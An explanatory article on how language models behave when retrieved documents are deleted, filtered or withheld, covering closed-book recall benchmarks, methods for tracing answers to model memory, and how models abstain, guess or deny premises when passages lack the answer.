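# How language models behave when retrieval is withheld, filtered or restricted

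## What does it mean to withhold retrieval, and how is an answer traced to memory?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns to do this by training on an enormous amount of text, and it learns many facts in the process. A large model can usually state that the singer Geri Halliwell is famous for being in the Spice Girls without looking anything up. Many deployed systems still search a collection of documents for material on the question and give the model what they find before it answers.

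An answer from such a system can therefore come from retrieved text or from what the model learned in training, and the operator directly controls only the retrieved text. Deleting a document, blocking a website or switching off the search tool does not change the model, so it may still give the same answer if it learned the fact in training.

Tavakoli and Sanderson (2026), in *Deletion Isn’t Enough*, list privacy requests, changes in who may read a company's files, retracted or unlicensed sources, and leaked credentials as reasons to remove an answer. They warn that deleting or filtering records does not by itself guarantee that a system stops stating what the records said. *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (2025) presents retrieval more hopefully, as an aid to forgetting, since the operator need only change the knowledge base and can leave the model alone. The two views are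 partly compatible, because editing the documents determines what a search can return, but the answer also depends on what the model already holds. That differs between facts and between models, so it has to be measured.

### Facts in the weights

Training sets the values of a very large collection of numbers, the model's weights or parameters. Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, write a model that works from its weights alone as

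y = f_θ(x)

where x is the input, θ the weights and y the output. Nothing else enters. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, call the information in the weights parametric knowledge, and they test for it by asking questions without supplying any documents. Such a test is closed-book, like an exam without notes.

Researchers who study the insides of models attribute most factual recall to the feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers). *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case. The words "Michael" and "Jordan" each activate a pattern inside the model, and a feed-forward layer combines the two into a single pattern for the basketball player. A second set of weights in the same layer connects that pattern to others, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player", and adds them to the representation the model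 uses to predict words. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that one name can call up several facts at once in this way. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the arrangement to a table of keys and values, with the name as the key and the facts as the value.

Unlike a table, a real model has no entry for Geri Halliwell that an operator could find and erase. It represents far more features than it has neurons, so each feature is spread over many neurons, and each neuron serves many features. Methods exist for editing facts in the weights, but unlike restricting retrieval, they change the model itself.

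### From question to answer with retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a search to the process. Before any question arrives, the operator assembles a searchable collection of documents, called a datastore, usually cuts them into passages, and builds an index over them. Some indexes match words. The common BM25 method, for example, ranks a passage by how often the query's words occur in it, giving rare words more weight. Other indexes represent each passage as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together.

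Now a user asks, "What is Geri Halliwell famous for?" The system sends the question, or a rewritten version of it, to the index, which returns a ranked list of passages. The system keeps the "top k" passages, where k is often between three and ten. Suppose the first is from Halliwell's biography, the second from a history of the Spice Girls and the third from an article about British pop in the 1990s. The system pastes these passages into the prompt next to the question, and the model answers, "the Spice Girls". A passage that contains the answer to a test question is called a gold passage, and here the first two qualify.

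Asai and colleagues write the two steps as z = f_R,I(x) and y = f_θ(x, z). The retriever R uses the index I to find passages z for the question x, and the model then answers from the question and the passages together. The second formula still includes the model's weights θ, so retrieval adds a source to parametric knowledge without replacing it. A reader therefore can't tell from the answer "the Spice Girls" alone whether the model copied it from the biography or would have produced it anyway.

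In a newer arrangement, called a search agent, the model decides when to call the search tool, reads the results, and may search again with different words. An answer still has the same two possible sources.

### Ways of withholding documents

An operator can take the whole search tool away, which leaves the model to answer closed-book. Most restrictions in practice are narrower than that.

Record deletion removes particular documents from the datastore and rebuilds the index without them. Retrieval-time filtering leaves the index unchanged and removes forbidden documents from the search results. If the operator has forbidden Halliwell's biography and it ranks first, the filter drops it and the next permitted passages move up, so the model still receives the usual number. Tavakoli and Sanderson note that some systems cannot fill the gap and provide fewer passages. A filter takes effect at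 once, without a rebuild, but the forbidden text stays in the index and the filter has to catch it every time.

After deletion or filtering, the prompt can look ordinary. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) observe in *Search Engines Never Say No* that a standard search tool returns its best passages even when the index holds no answer, so a failed search looks like a successful one. They therefore tried a tool that returns a refusal. In some conditions the model received an empty list or a bare code for "no result". In others it received a sentence explaining that the index might not contain the information, sometimes with advice to try another query or answer "unknown". Unlike deletion and filtering, these messages give the model a sign that something is missing.

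Operators also limit retrieval by date or source, for example by searching only approved publishers or only documents older than a certain day. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests a date limit using the wiki of the video game Minecraft. Its datastore holds the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, and its unanswerable questions concern things that the wiki documented only later. A date limit on the datastore does not change the model's weights, so a fact is missing from both only if it is also newer than the model's knowledge cut-off, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing.

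All of these measures except removing search entirely act on documents, but an operator often wants to withhold a single fact. Tavakoli and Sanderson give the example of a record stating that Alice works at Acme Corp, that Bob is her colleague and that Alice has a certain medical condition. Removing the record to protect Alice also removes harmless information about Bob, and her condition can still be retrieved if another record mentions it.

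### What can happen next

Suppose the operator has removed Halliwell's biography and the history of the band. The model may still answer "the Spice Girls" from its weights, which is called closed-book fallback. It may also find the answer in a document the operator overlooked, such as an interview in which another member talks about her bandmates. The user sees the same answer in both cases. The model may also name the wrong group, or reply that it cannot find the answer, which is called abstention.

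A model can also deny that the thing it was asked about exists, which is easy to mistake for abstention. Thakur and colleagues asked models how many armor points copper horse armor provides in Minecraft. The correct answer is 4, but the item was added to the wiki after their cut-off, and the retrieved pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points, then gave the figure for golden armor. Llama 3.3 70B, running without retrieval, made up a figure of 8.

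Qwen3's response is a premise denial, meaning it asserts that the thing in the question does not exist when the model only lacks information about it. Thakur and colleagues do not count this as a correct abstention, and would not even if the denial were true, because the model has no grounds for it. If an operator wants to withhold a fact, a premise denial does that, but it puts a false statement in the fact's place.

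Whether a correct answer from memory is a good outcome depends on why the document is missing, which an accuracy score does not measure. The answer helps the user if the search failed by accident, but it is a breach if the operator removed the document because nobody should learn what it said.

### Tracing the answer

Researchers cannot tell an answer's source from its text, so they change the sources available to the model and check whether the answer changes. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, describe a clear version of this method for limited memory language models (LMLMs), which learn in training to look facts up in an external database instead of storing them in their weights. The same comparison works for ordinary models.

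It treats each fact f as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Geri Halliwell, famous for, Spice Girls), and puts the same question to the same model in three states:

- FULL: the fact is in the datastore and retrieval is on.
- DEL-ON: the fact is gone from the datastore and retrieval is on.
- DEL-OFF: the fact is gone and retrieval is off.

Let Y(f, state) be the model's answer in a given state and o the correct object. Parametric leakage is then

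L(f) = 1 if Y(f, DEL-OFF) = o, and 0 otherwise.

A correct answer in this state has no document behind it, so it must have come from the weights or from a guess. Retrieval-mediated correctness is

R(f) = 1 if Y(f, DEL-ON) = o and Y(f, DEL-OFF) ≠ o, and 0 otherwise.

This picks out the facts that the model gets right after the deletion, but only with a search. Averaging L and R over all the facts in a test gives two rates.

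In an invented example, the model answers questions about 100 facts and gets 88 right in the FULL state. After deletion, the results are as follows.

| Invented example, 100 facts | Correct with retrieval off | Not correct with retrieval off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with retrieval on | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Not correct with retrieval on | 4 | 75 | 79 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

A before-and-after comparison would show a fall from 88 correct answers to 21, but not where those 21 came from. The third state helps to separate the sources. The leakage rate is 16 per cent (12 + 4) and the rate of retrieval-mediated correctness is 9 per cent. These add up to 25, not 21, because the model got four facts right on its own but wrong when it had passages to read, presumably because irrelevant text misled it. Raeesi and Roed give the general rule that accuracy in DEL-ON equals the average of L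 plus the average of R, minus the share of facts in that lower-left cell. Here that is 16 + 9 − 4 = 21.

The model can produce the 12 answers in the upper-left cell without documents, but in the DEL-ON run it may have read some of them in a surviving passage. L measures what the weights can supply, which may differ from what they supplied in a given run. The 75 facts in the lower-right cell could be abstentions, confident errors or a mix of both. Neither formula distinguishes between the two, so a useful audit counts abstentions separately.

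Chandradevan and colleagues also distinguished remembered answers from retrieved ones, but used a different method. They left the search tool on but deleted every passage from the articles that held the answer, along with any other passage containing the answer in words. They then checked all 266,969 passages that their agents had received in the deletion runs and found the answer in none of them, so they attribute any correct answer to memory. Tavakoli and Sanderson compare a system before removal, after deletion and under filtering. Their comparison shows whether the system still discloses the information, but it doesn't always show where the information comes from, because it has no run with retrieval switched off.

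### What can mislead the comparison

The method assumes that the deletion was complete, which is hard to achieve. A fact about Geri Halliwell may also appear in a page filed under "Ginger Spice" or in a second copy of her biography. If the operator misses that page, R goes up, and the system appears to keep its answer after the fact was deleted, when the fact was still there to retrieve. Tavakoli and Sanderson therefore extend each deletion to the target page's aliases and redirects. In the tests by Chandradevan and colleagues, an extra check for answer strings removed at least one further passage in 27 per cent of searches. This happened more often with Claude models because they often put a likely answer from memory into the search query, which can steer the search towards copies that the deletion missed.

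Copies also arise inside the system. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, describes a user who tells an assistant about buying a fourth bicycle and later asks it to forget this. The assistant had congratulated the user and repeated the total, so deleting only the user's message would leave the number in the reply. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a test of deletion in AI agents, includes a procedure that retires every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilds it from the remaining records. It also includes a condition that stores a fact as three separate pieces, so a search for the complete string would find nothing to delete.

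Even when no copy of the answer survives, related material may be enough to work it out. Raeesi and Roed, for example, deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States but left one that named it as the seat of government. *MemCut* (2026) deleted the passages in AI assistants' stored conversations where users had disclosed particular facts. The assistants' accuracy on questions about those facts fell by 12 to 50 percentage points, yet 85 to 99 per cent of the facts could still be recovered from what was left. The remaining evidence was scattered, with only 1.8 per cent of it coming from the same session as the disclosure. Inference of this kind raises R when the third state is available. But a test like that of Chandradevan and colleagues, which looks for the answer in words, would wrongly count a model that pieced the answer together from clues as having remembered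 it.

Lucky guesses, by contrast, inflate L. A model with no knowledge still has an even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. Chandradevan and colleagues excluded such questions, along with those whose answers were bare numbers, years or very short words. They also required that the answer be findable before the deletion and absent from the next 50 passages after it. Only 257 of 2,837 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, passed every check. These checks make it much safer to attribute correct answers to memory, but they leave a small and rather unusual set of questions.

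A model can sometimes guess an answer from related knowledge. For example, a Minecraft player who knows that iron tools accept a certain enchantment may guess that new copper tools accept it too. Thakur and colleagues kept questions like this but still expected the model to abstain. They also asked the models their 300 unanswerable questions without retrieval. Frequent correct answers would suggest that the training data included the later wiki pages, while an occasional correct answer could be luck. Questions about facts too new for a model to have learned therefore help estimate how often guessing alone succeeds.

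A low value of L is also ambiguous, because a model may hold a fact but decline to state it, either because its instructions tell it to rely on documents or because its training has made it cautious. Ramesh asks whether the information in the bicycle example was gone or the assistant only avoided saying it. A single closed-book question cannot settle this, because different wording or permission to guess might bring out the answer. L is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the weights contain.

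Scoring also introduces errors. Mallen and colleagues mark a response as correct if any part of it exactly matches an accepted answer, so "I don't think she was in the Spice Girls" would be marked correct, and "she was Ginger Spice in a famous girl group" would be marked wrong unless the nickname was listed as an accepted answer. Chandradevan and colleagues, who also match strings, had a language model re-examine their scores. This check supported the abstention labels but found that the matching had marked some acceptable answers as wrong, so their figures for wrong answers are upper limits and their figures for correct recall are probably a little low. Thakur and colleagues used a language model as the judge from the start. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96 per cent of 70 sampled responses, and most of the disagreements concerned answers that first admitted ignorance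 and then denied that the item existed.

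## How much can a model answer with no retrieval at all?

With no documents or tools, the best models of 2026 correctly answer about two-thirds of a difficult set of professional questions, but they answer almost no questions that depend on obscure events of the previous three months. Both results come from closed-book tests, which researchers have used since 2020 to measure parametric knowledge.

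### Early history, 2020 to 2022

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) ran the first large test of this kind in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. They took T5, a Google model trained to fill in missing words in web text, trained it further on question-answer pairs, and then tested it on new questions with no accompanying text. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the smallest version (220 million parameters) scored 29.1 per cent and the largest (11 billion) scored 50.1 per cent. Further training on filling in names and dates from Wikipedia raised the largest version's score to 60.5 per cent. On Natural Questions, their best version scored 35.2 per cent, while the best document-searching system in their comparison scored 41.5 per cent.

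Automatic scoring understated these results. When Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers that the scoring had marked wrong, only 62 per cent were clearly wrong. Many of the others were correct but worded differently from the official answer, or missing from the official list. Roberts and colleagues also noted that T5 produced realistic-looking answers when it was unsure, and that their training method did not guarantee that the model would learn any particular fact.

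Mallen and colleagues then asked which facts a model learns. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions covering 16 types of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. For each question, they recorded the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how often people discuss the subject on the web. Counting mentions in the training text would have been more direct, but that requires a lot of computation, and the makers of models such as GPT-3 had not released the text.

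GPT-3, the strongest of the ten models, answered 35 per cent of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose with the subject's popularity for almost every kind of relation, and this correlation was stronger in larger models. Size helped mainly with subjects that drew more than 10,000 views a month. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15 per cent, one with 20 billion scored 16 per cent, and GPT-3 scored 19 per cent. Some of these correct answers were guesses, because a person's name often suggests a nationality, and a model that answers "red" to every question about colour will sometimes be right.

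Page views are a coarse measure of how often a fact appears in training text, since a famous person's page may have millions of readers while some detail of their life appears in a single book. *NanoKnow* (2026) examines the training text directly, using nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public. At every size, the models were more accurate on questions that the training text supported. Larger models also answered more questions from memory and, on average, gained relatively less from a passage containing the answer.

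### Accuracy and wrong answers in current models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much harder test of 6,000 questions. The questions are drawn from authoritative sources in law, health, software engineering and three other fields, and are meant to be ones only an expert could answer. The models receive no documents or tools and are told to answer only if confident, because an abstention is better than a wrong answer.

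This makes it possible to measure separately how much a model knows and what it does when it doesn't know. If c is the number of correct answers, p the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The hallucination rate leaves out questions the model got right, so it does not give the share of all answers that are wrong. The last column of the table below gives that share, calculated from the other two figures. The 2025 results come from Jackson and colleagues, and the 2026 results from Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the test.

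| Model | Year of result | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% |

The highest accuracy rose from 39 per cent in November 2025 to 67 per cent in September 2026. Grok 4 and Fable 5 have nearly the same hallucination rate, but Fable 5 gave far fewer wrong answers because it answered more questions correctly. Fable 5.1 was slightly more accurate than Fable 5 but also guessed more, attempting 93.4 per cent of the questions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 also answers more often when uncertain than its predecessor did, and its hallucination rate rose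 by 14 points to 50 per cent.

The Fable 5 scores are slightly uncertain because some answers may have come from another Claude model. Anthropic's safety system passed about 8 per cent of tasks to that model across Artificial Analysis's (2026) whole set of tests.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis updated its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark to remove questions that had become too easy. On the new version, v1.1, Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at 54. That score and its hallucination rate of 11 per cent imply that it answers about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and 5 per cent wrongly. Fable 5.1's net score of 46 implies that it answers about 22 per cent wrongly. If an operator took away the documents and gave both models the same instruction to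 abstain, Fable would disclose somewhat more true facts but also make about four times as many false claims.

Small open models differ in the same way. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Llama-3-8B correctly answered 41 per cent of the questions it was expected to answer, but abstained on only 11 per cent of those where it should have abstained. Qwen3-8B abstained on all the questions where it should have, but also on 36 per cent of those it was expected to answer. A model with a low rate of wrong answers can therefore also be abstaining on questions it could have answered correctly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) scores recall separately from the use of documents, since a model that summarises a supplied document well may still struggle to answer from memory.

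Artificial Analysis also found that accuracy correlated strongly with size among models with published weights, whereas Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on unpopular subjects stayed flat as models grew. The results may differ because the two tests define difficulty differently. A point of contract law can be too specialised for most people and still appear in thousands of documents, but an unpopular subject in PopQA may have very little text about it anywhere.

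### Search questions without search

Some tests meant to measure searching depend heavily on memory. BrowseComp, for example, has 1,266 questions that each give indirect clues and ask for the one person, place or thing that fits them all. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports how models scored without any tools on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, and two broader tests, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. Across 24 pairings of a model with a benchmark, scores ranged from 20.4 to 62.0 per cent, with a mean of 38.9. Kimi K2.6 had the highest score, on BrowseComp-ZH, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5 per cent on BrowseComp.

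These scores are pass@4, which means that the model tries each question four times and gets credit if any attempt is correct. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

and a model that was right only 11.6 per cent of the time would score 38.9. Real attempts are not independent, because a model gets some questions right every time and others never. The mean of 38.9 is therefore compatible with a single-attempt accuracy anywhere from 9.7 per cent, if the models solved each credited question just once in four tries, to 38.9 per cent, if they solved it every time.

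Pass@4 overstates the model's performance for an ordinary user, who asks once. It is more relevant to someone trying to extract a withheld fact, who can ask repeatedly but still has to work out which of the four answers is correct.

Two other features of the test push the scores up. The researchers told the models to make their best educated guess when uncertain, the opposite of the instruction in AA-Omniscience, so the results don't measure how often a model would abstain. Humanity's Last Exam also tests reasoning as well as knowledge, so a model may work out some answers it never learned. The figures are best read as the share of questions a model can answer correctly at all, given several tries and encouragement to guess.

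### Recent and obscure facts

The same researchers wrote 335 new questions, each needing at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. They drew these facts from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, and excluded widely reported events. One question leads to an eight-minute documentary from March 2026. Independent checkers searched for older pages with the same information and discarded a question if these could replace every recent page.

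Without tools, every model scored below 2 per cent. Greater difficulty does not seem to explain the drop, because people searching the web solved 31 per cent of the new questions and 30 per cent of a sample from BrowseComp. But the new questions are more recent and more obscure, so it is unclear how much each property contributes to the drop.

A wrong answer does not always mean that the model lacks the requested fact. One question asks for the year of a security flaw in an email marketing tool, and the answer is 2020. To identify the tool, the solver has to compare the severity of its flaw with that of another flaw disclosed in 2026. A model might know about the older flaw but be unable to tell that the question refers to it.

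*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recent information with 400 English and 400 Chinese questions, which AI agents wrote from live web pages. Each answer depends on information that became available on or after 1 January 2026, though some clues are older. The scores are averages over three runs, so they are closer to what a user would get by asking once. Without tools, most of the 12 models scored below 5 per cent. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 9.0 per cent in English and 14.0 in Chinese, compared with 46.2 and 38.3 with tools. The paper's introduction says all scores without tools were below 11 per cent, but its Chinese results exceed that.

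Model size did not help when the models had no tools. English accuracy stayed between 0.8 and 2.9 per cent across four Qwen3.5 models with 27 to 397 billion parameters, although the largest did much better than the smallest when both could search. A larger model can store more of its training data, but that does not help with events after the data was collected.

A fact that is too recent for one model to know may be known to newer models, which train on newer text. Wang and colleagues plan to test their questions every year without tools and replace any that most of the leading models can answer. An operator who relied on a fact being recent would have to repeat the closed-book test whenever the underlying model changed.

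### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

A model may also fail to produce a fact that it has stored. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) investigated whether training in reasoning makes such facts easier to recall. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. They usually learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

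The first part of the study compared eight reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. On MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test about medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1 per cent and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 77.8. The researchers then told both models to work down the hierarchy of codes before answering. For procedure code 57.95, this meant recalling the chapter, then the group of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and finally the procedure itself, replacement of a urinary catheter. With this prompt V3 rose to 71.7 per cent and R1 to 79.2, which cut the gap from 23.7 points to 7.5. The prompt contained no medical facts, so V3 must already have held much of the information it had failed to use in its first answers.

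Reasoning also helped on PopQA, which has no answer options. Qwen2.5-32B's score rose from 25.2 to 38.6 per cent, and the reasoning version of Kimi-K2.5 reached 70.0 per cent when it explained its answers. That is twice GPT-3's score in 2022, although the prompts and scoring differ. Reasoning did not always help, though. In a test on the hierarchy of patent codes, V3 recalled short paths better than R1, and R1 did better only on longer ones.

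Released models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on two Qwen3 models. They counted how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question occur together in a large body of text. They trained on questions whose subject and answer never occurred together and tested on questions whose subject and answer often did, using only questions the model had failed in three runs. The two sets shared no types of relation, so a model could not improve on the test set by practising the same type of question.

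Reinforcement learning on the first set raised accuracy on the second from zero to 10.1 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.05 per cent for the 30-billion-parameter one. Ordinary supervised training on the same data, which shows the model the correct answers, reached only 0.96 and 0.64 per cent. The researchers varied the method on the smaller model and found that continuing to generate new attempts as the model changed mattered most. Training once on a fixed batch of the model's own correct answers gave 2.40 per cent accuracy, while renewing the batch throughout training gave 9.62 per cent.

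The test facts were never in the new training data, so the model could not have learned them during the experiment. It may have become better at recalling them, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, or partly just better at guessing. The counts also only approximate what the Qwen models saw in their original training. Even so, the result is a reason to be less confident that a model lacks a fact because it failed one closed-book test. After the new training, the smaller model correctly answered about a tenth of the questions it had previously missed three times.

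### Which facts remain

A model is most likely to reproduce a fact without retrieval if the fact was public well before the model's knowledge cut-off and appears in many documents. Geri Halliwell's membership of the Spice Girls easily meets both conditions. Models can often reproduce specialist knowledge too, as the AA-Omniscience scores show, so an operator cannot assume that removing retrieval will keep a little-known fact out of a model's answers.

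Without retrieval, a model usually cannot answer questions about events after its training cut-off, or about many details that few documents mention. None of the closed-book tests described here covers private records, but a model cannot recall a file that was never in its training data. It can still guess the contents, or its training data may include the same information from another source. An employee's medical condition may appear only in an internal file, but newspapers may already have reported a planned merger described in the same folder.

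### What a correct answer shows about memory

A correct closed-book answer shows that the model can produce the fact, but not that it has memorised any document word for word. It may have learned the fact from hundreds of differently worded pages without being able to reproduce any of them. It may also have combined several facts it knows separately. This is especially likely with BrowseComp questions, where a model with broad knowledge can test candidates against the clues until one fits. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore treats its closed-book scores as a measure of what models can answer without retrieval, and states that they do not prove memorisation.

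In some cases the model may have memorised the test answers. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that answers to BrowseComp have leaked into public data. A model trained on that data could answer correctly while knowing little about the subject, which would make its general knowledge look broader than it is.

Whether a model remembered a fact, worked it out or guessed it matters to a publisher who wants to know if the model has stored an article, but much less to an operator trying to keep the fact from users, who learn it in any case.

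## What happens when the retrieved passages lack the answer?

A failed search usually still returns passages, unlike a closed-book test, which gives the model nothing to read. A system that searches only once has to reply based on those passages. How often such systems answer from memory, answer wrongly or abstain varies greatly between tests.

In one test, GPT-4o correctly answered 61 per cent of the questions whose passages held too little information. In another, a small Llama model abstained every time, although it could answer most of the questions from memory.

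### Sufficient context

A passage can be relevant to a question without answering it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, therefore set relevance aside and asked whether the retrieved text contains enough information. In their definition, a question Q has sufficient context C if and only if

there exists an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C.

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), who took part in the same research, illustrate this in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* with the question of which famous laboratory contained the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A text placing room 404 at CERN is sufficient to answer it, while one explaining that the error appears when a page has moved or the user has mistyped the address is closely related but insufficient.

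The definition allows a reader to combine facts in up to four steps, but not to assume missing ones. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the true answer, so an operator could use it on live questions, and a text can count as sufficient even if it is wrong.

Joren and colleagues used a language model to rate their question-and-text pairs, and checked its ratings against human labels on 115 deliberately difficult pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93 per cent of the labels, while a simple search for the accepted answer in the text matched 81 per cent. Given the 7 per cent error rate, some of the pairs rated insufficient probably did contain the answer, which would make models look a little better at answering without it than they are.

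### Answers without sufficient context

The researchers gave four models questions from three collections: FreshQA, which asks about facts that change over time; HotpotQA, which draws on Wikipedia; and MuSiQue, whose questions each require two to four linked facts. The rater judged the retrieved text sufficient for 77 per cent of the FreshQA questions but only 45 per cent of the MuSiQue questions. The table gives the share of correct answers where the text was insufficient.

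| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 61% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41% | 50% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 40% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7% | 10% | 38% |

Memory accounts for many of these answers. GPT-4o answered 48 per cent of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any documents. But when given passages, the models also correctly answered some questions that they had failed on their own. Some of these answers were lucky guesses. For others, the retrieved text supplied part of the answer and the model's memory supplied the rest. One question asked which role the star of *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text listed actresses but not their roles in the sitcom, so the model had to know the role already. Testing a model without documents can underestimate what a system will disclose, because a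 harmless passage may supply the connecting fact that the model lacked.

When the models did not answer correctly, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. On the 52 hand-labelled pairs with insufficient text, five models were right in 8 to 23 per cent of cases, wrong in 15 to 40 per cent, and abstained in 50 to 73 per cent.

Rashtchian and Juan report a more dramatic result for Gemma, which answered 10.2 per cent of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1 per cent wrongly with insufficient context. They suggest that any additional text makes a model more confident, so that it guesses where it would otherwise have abstained. However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers only the questions for which retrieval had failed, and these may well be harder than the full set used for the first.

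The prompt may also have contributed. Joren and colleagues told the models to use only the search results and to end with "The answer is:", but gave them no wording for declining. In a separate test on smaller models, they added an instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, both with and without documents. Retrieval then raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of wrong answers on MuSiQue only from 20.8 to 26.8 per cent, and lowered it slightly on HotpotQA. These figures combine cases with sufficient and insufficient text, so they may understate the harm from insufficient text. Still, Gemma's sixfold rise does not appear to be a typical effect of adding retrieval.

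### A model that always abstained

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B small enough to run on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. The main experiment measured the effect of tampering with retrieved passages, but its control runs are more relevant here. In the two conditions with passages, the prompt instructed the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to say "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient.

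| Condition (147 runs each) | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| No passages, told to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| Passages from an ordinary search | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true passages about something else | 0% | 100% |

Without passages, the model correctly answered that the American football player Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers. When an ordinary search returned passages that lacked this fact, it replied "Not enough information". With unrelated passages, it never answered from memory. An operator who restricts retrieval to keep facts from users would want this behaviour.

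The experiment is too small to guarantee that the model will abstain on similar questions, though. The 147 runs in each condition used only 37 distinct questions, all about well-known subjects. Even if the model abstained on all 37, the true rate of answering for similar questions could be as high as 8 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/37), at 95 per cent confidence). The closed-book runs also had to use a different instruction, so their six-point advantage over ordinary retrieval, a difference of nine runs, cannot be attributed solely to the absence of passages.

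Abstention is also harder to score than it looks. Fasolino identified it by phrases such as "not enough information" and checked for these before judging whether the answer was correct. A reply that declined and then named the team anyway would presumably count as an abstention. Similarly, in the tampering experiment, 57.6 per cent of the replies that repeated a planted falsehood also declined to commit to an answer. Anyone using abstention to measure whether a system withholds a fact should therefore also search the whole reply for that fact.

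### Questions about things added later

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about Minecraft. Their March 2025 copy of the game's wiki could answer 700 of the questions, and the other 300 were about later additions. Thirteen of the models could run with or without written-out reasoning, or "thinking", which made 40 configurations. The models could use both the retrieved pages and their own knowledge. Guessing or denying a question's premise did not count as a correct abstention.

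The table shows average results. The row for other answers is the remainder, calculated from the two rows above it.

| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: other answers | about 51% | about 30% | about 36% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

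One search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations. Llama 3.3 70B made up a figure for copper horse armor without retrieval, but abstained when it was given the wiki's pages. Those pages listed the other kinds of horse armor, which may have made copper's absence easier to detect.

This seems to contradict Joren and colleagues, who found that retrieval made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, abstained on 84 per cent of questions without retrieval and 52 per cent with it. But their figures include questions that the retrieved text could answer, where fewer abstentions are an improvement. Without documents, their models also abstained much more often than the Minecraft models, which mostly guessed or denied the premise, so retrieval could not increase abstention as much.

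Additional searches undid part of the gain. When Thakur and colleagues let the models request up to two more searches, correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search on a question about the Sulfur Cube, a creature it did not know. After searching again, it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. The experiment does not separate the effect of the extra searches from that of the extra text. However, adding both query rewriting and a second model to rank the passages reduced correct abstention in all 12 models tested, even with a single search. These additions are meant to find passages closer to the question, and a close match that lacks the answer may be especially misleading. Search agents, which choose when to search again, face this problem at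 every step.

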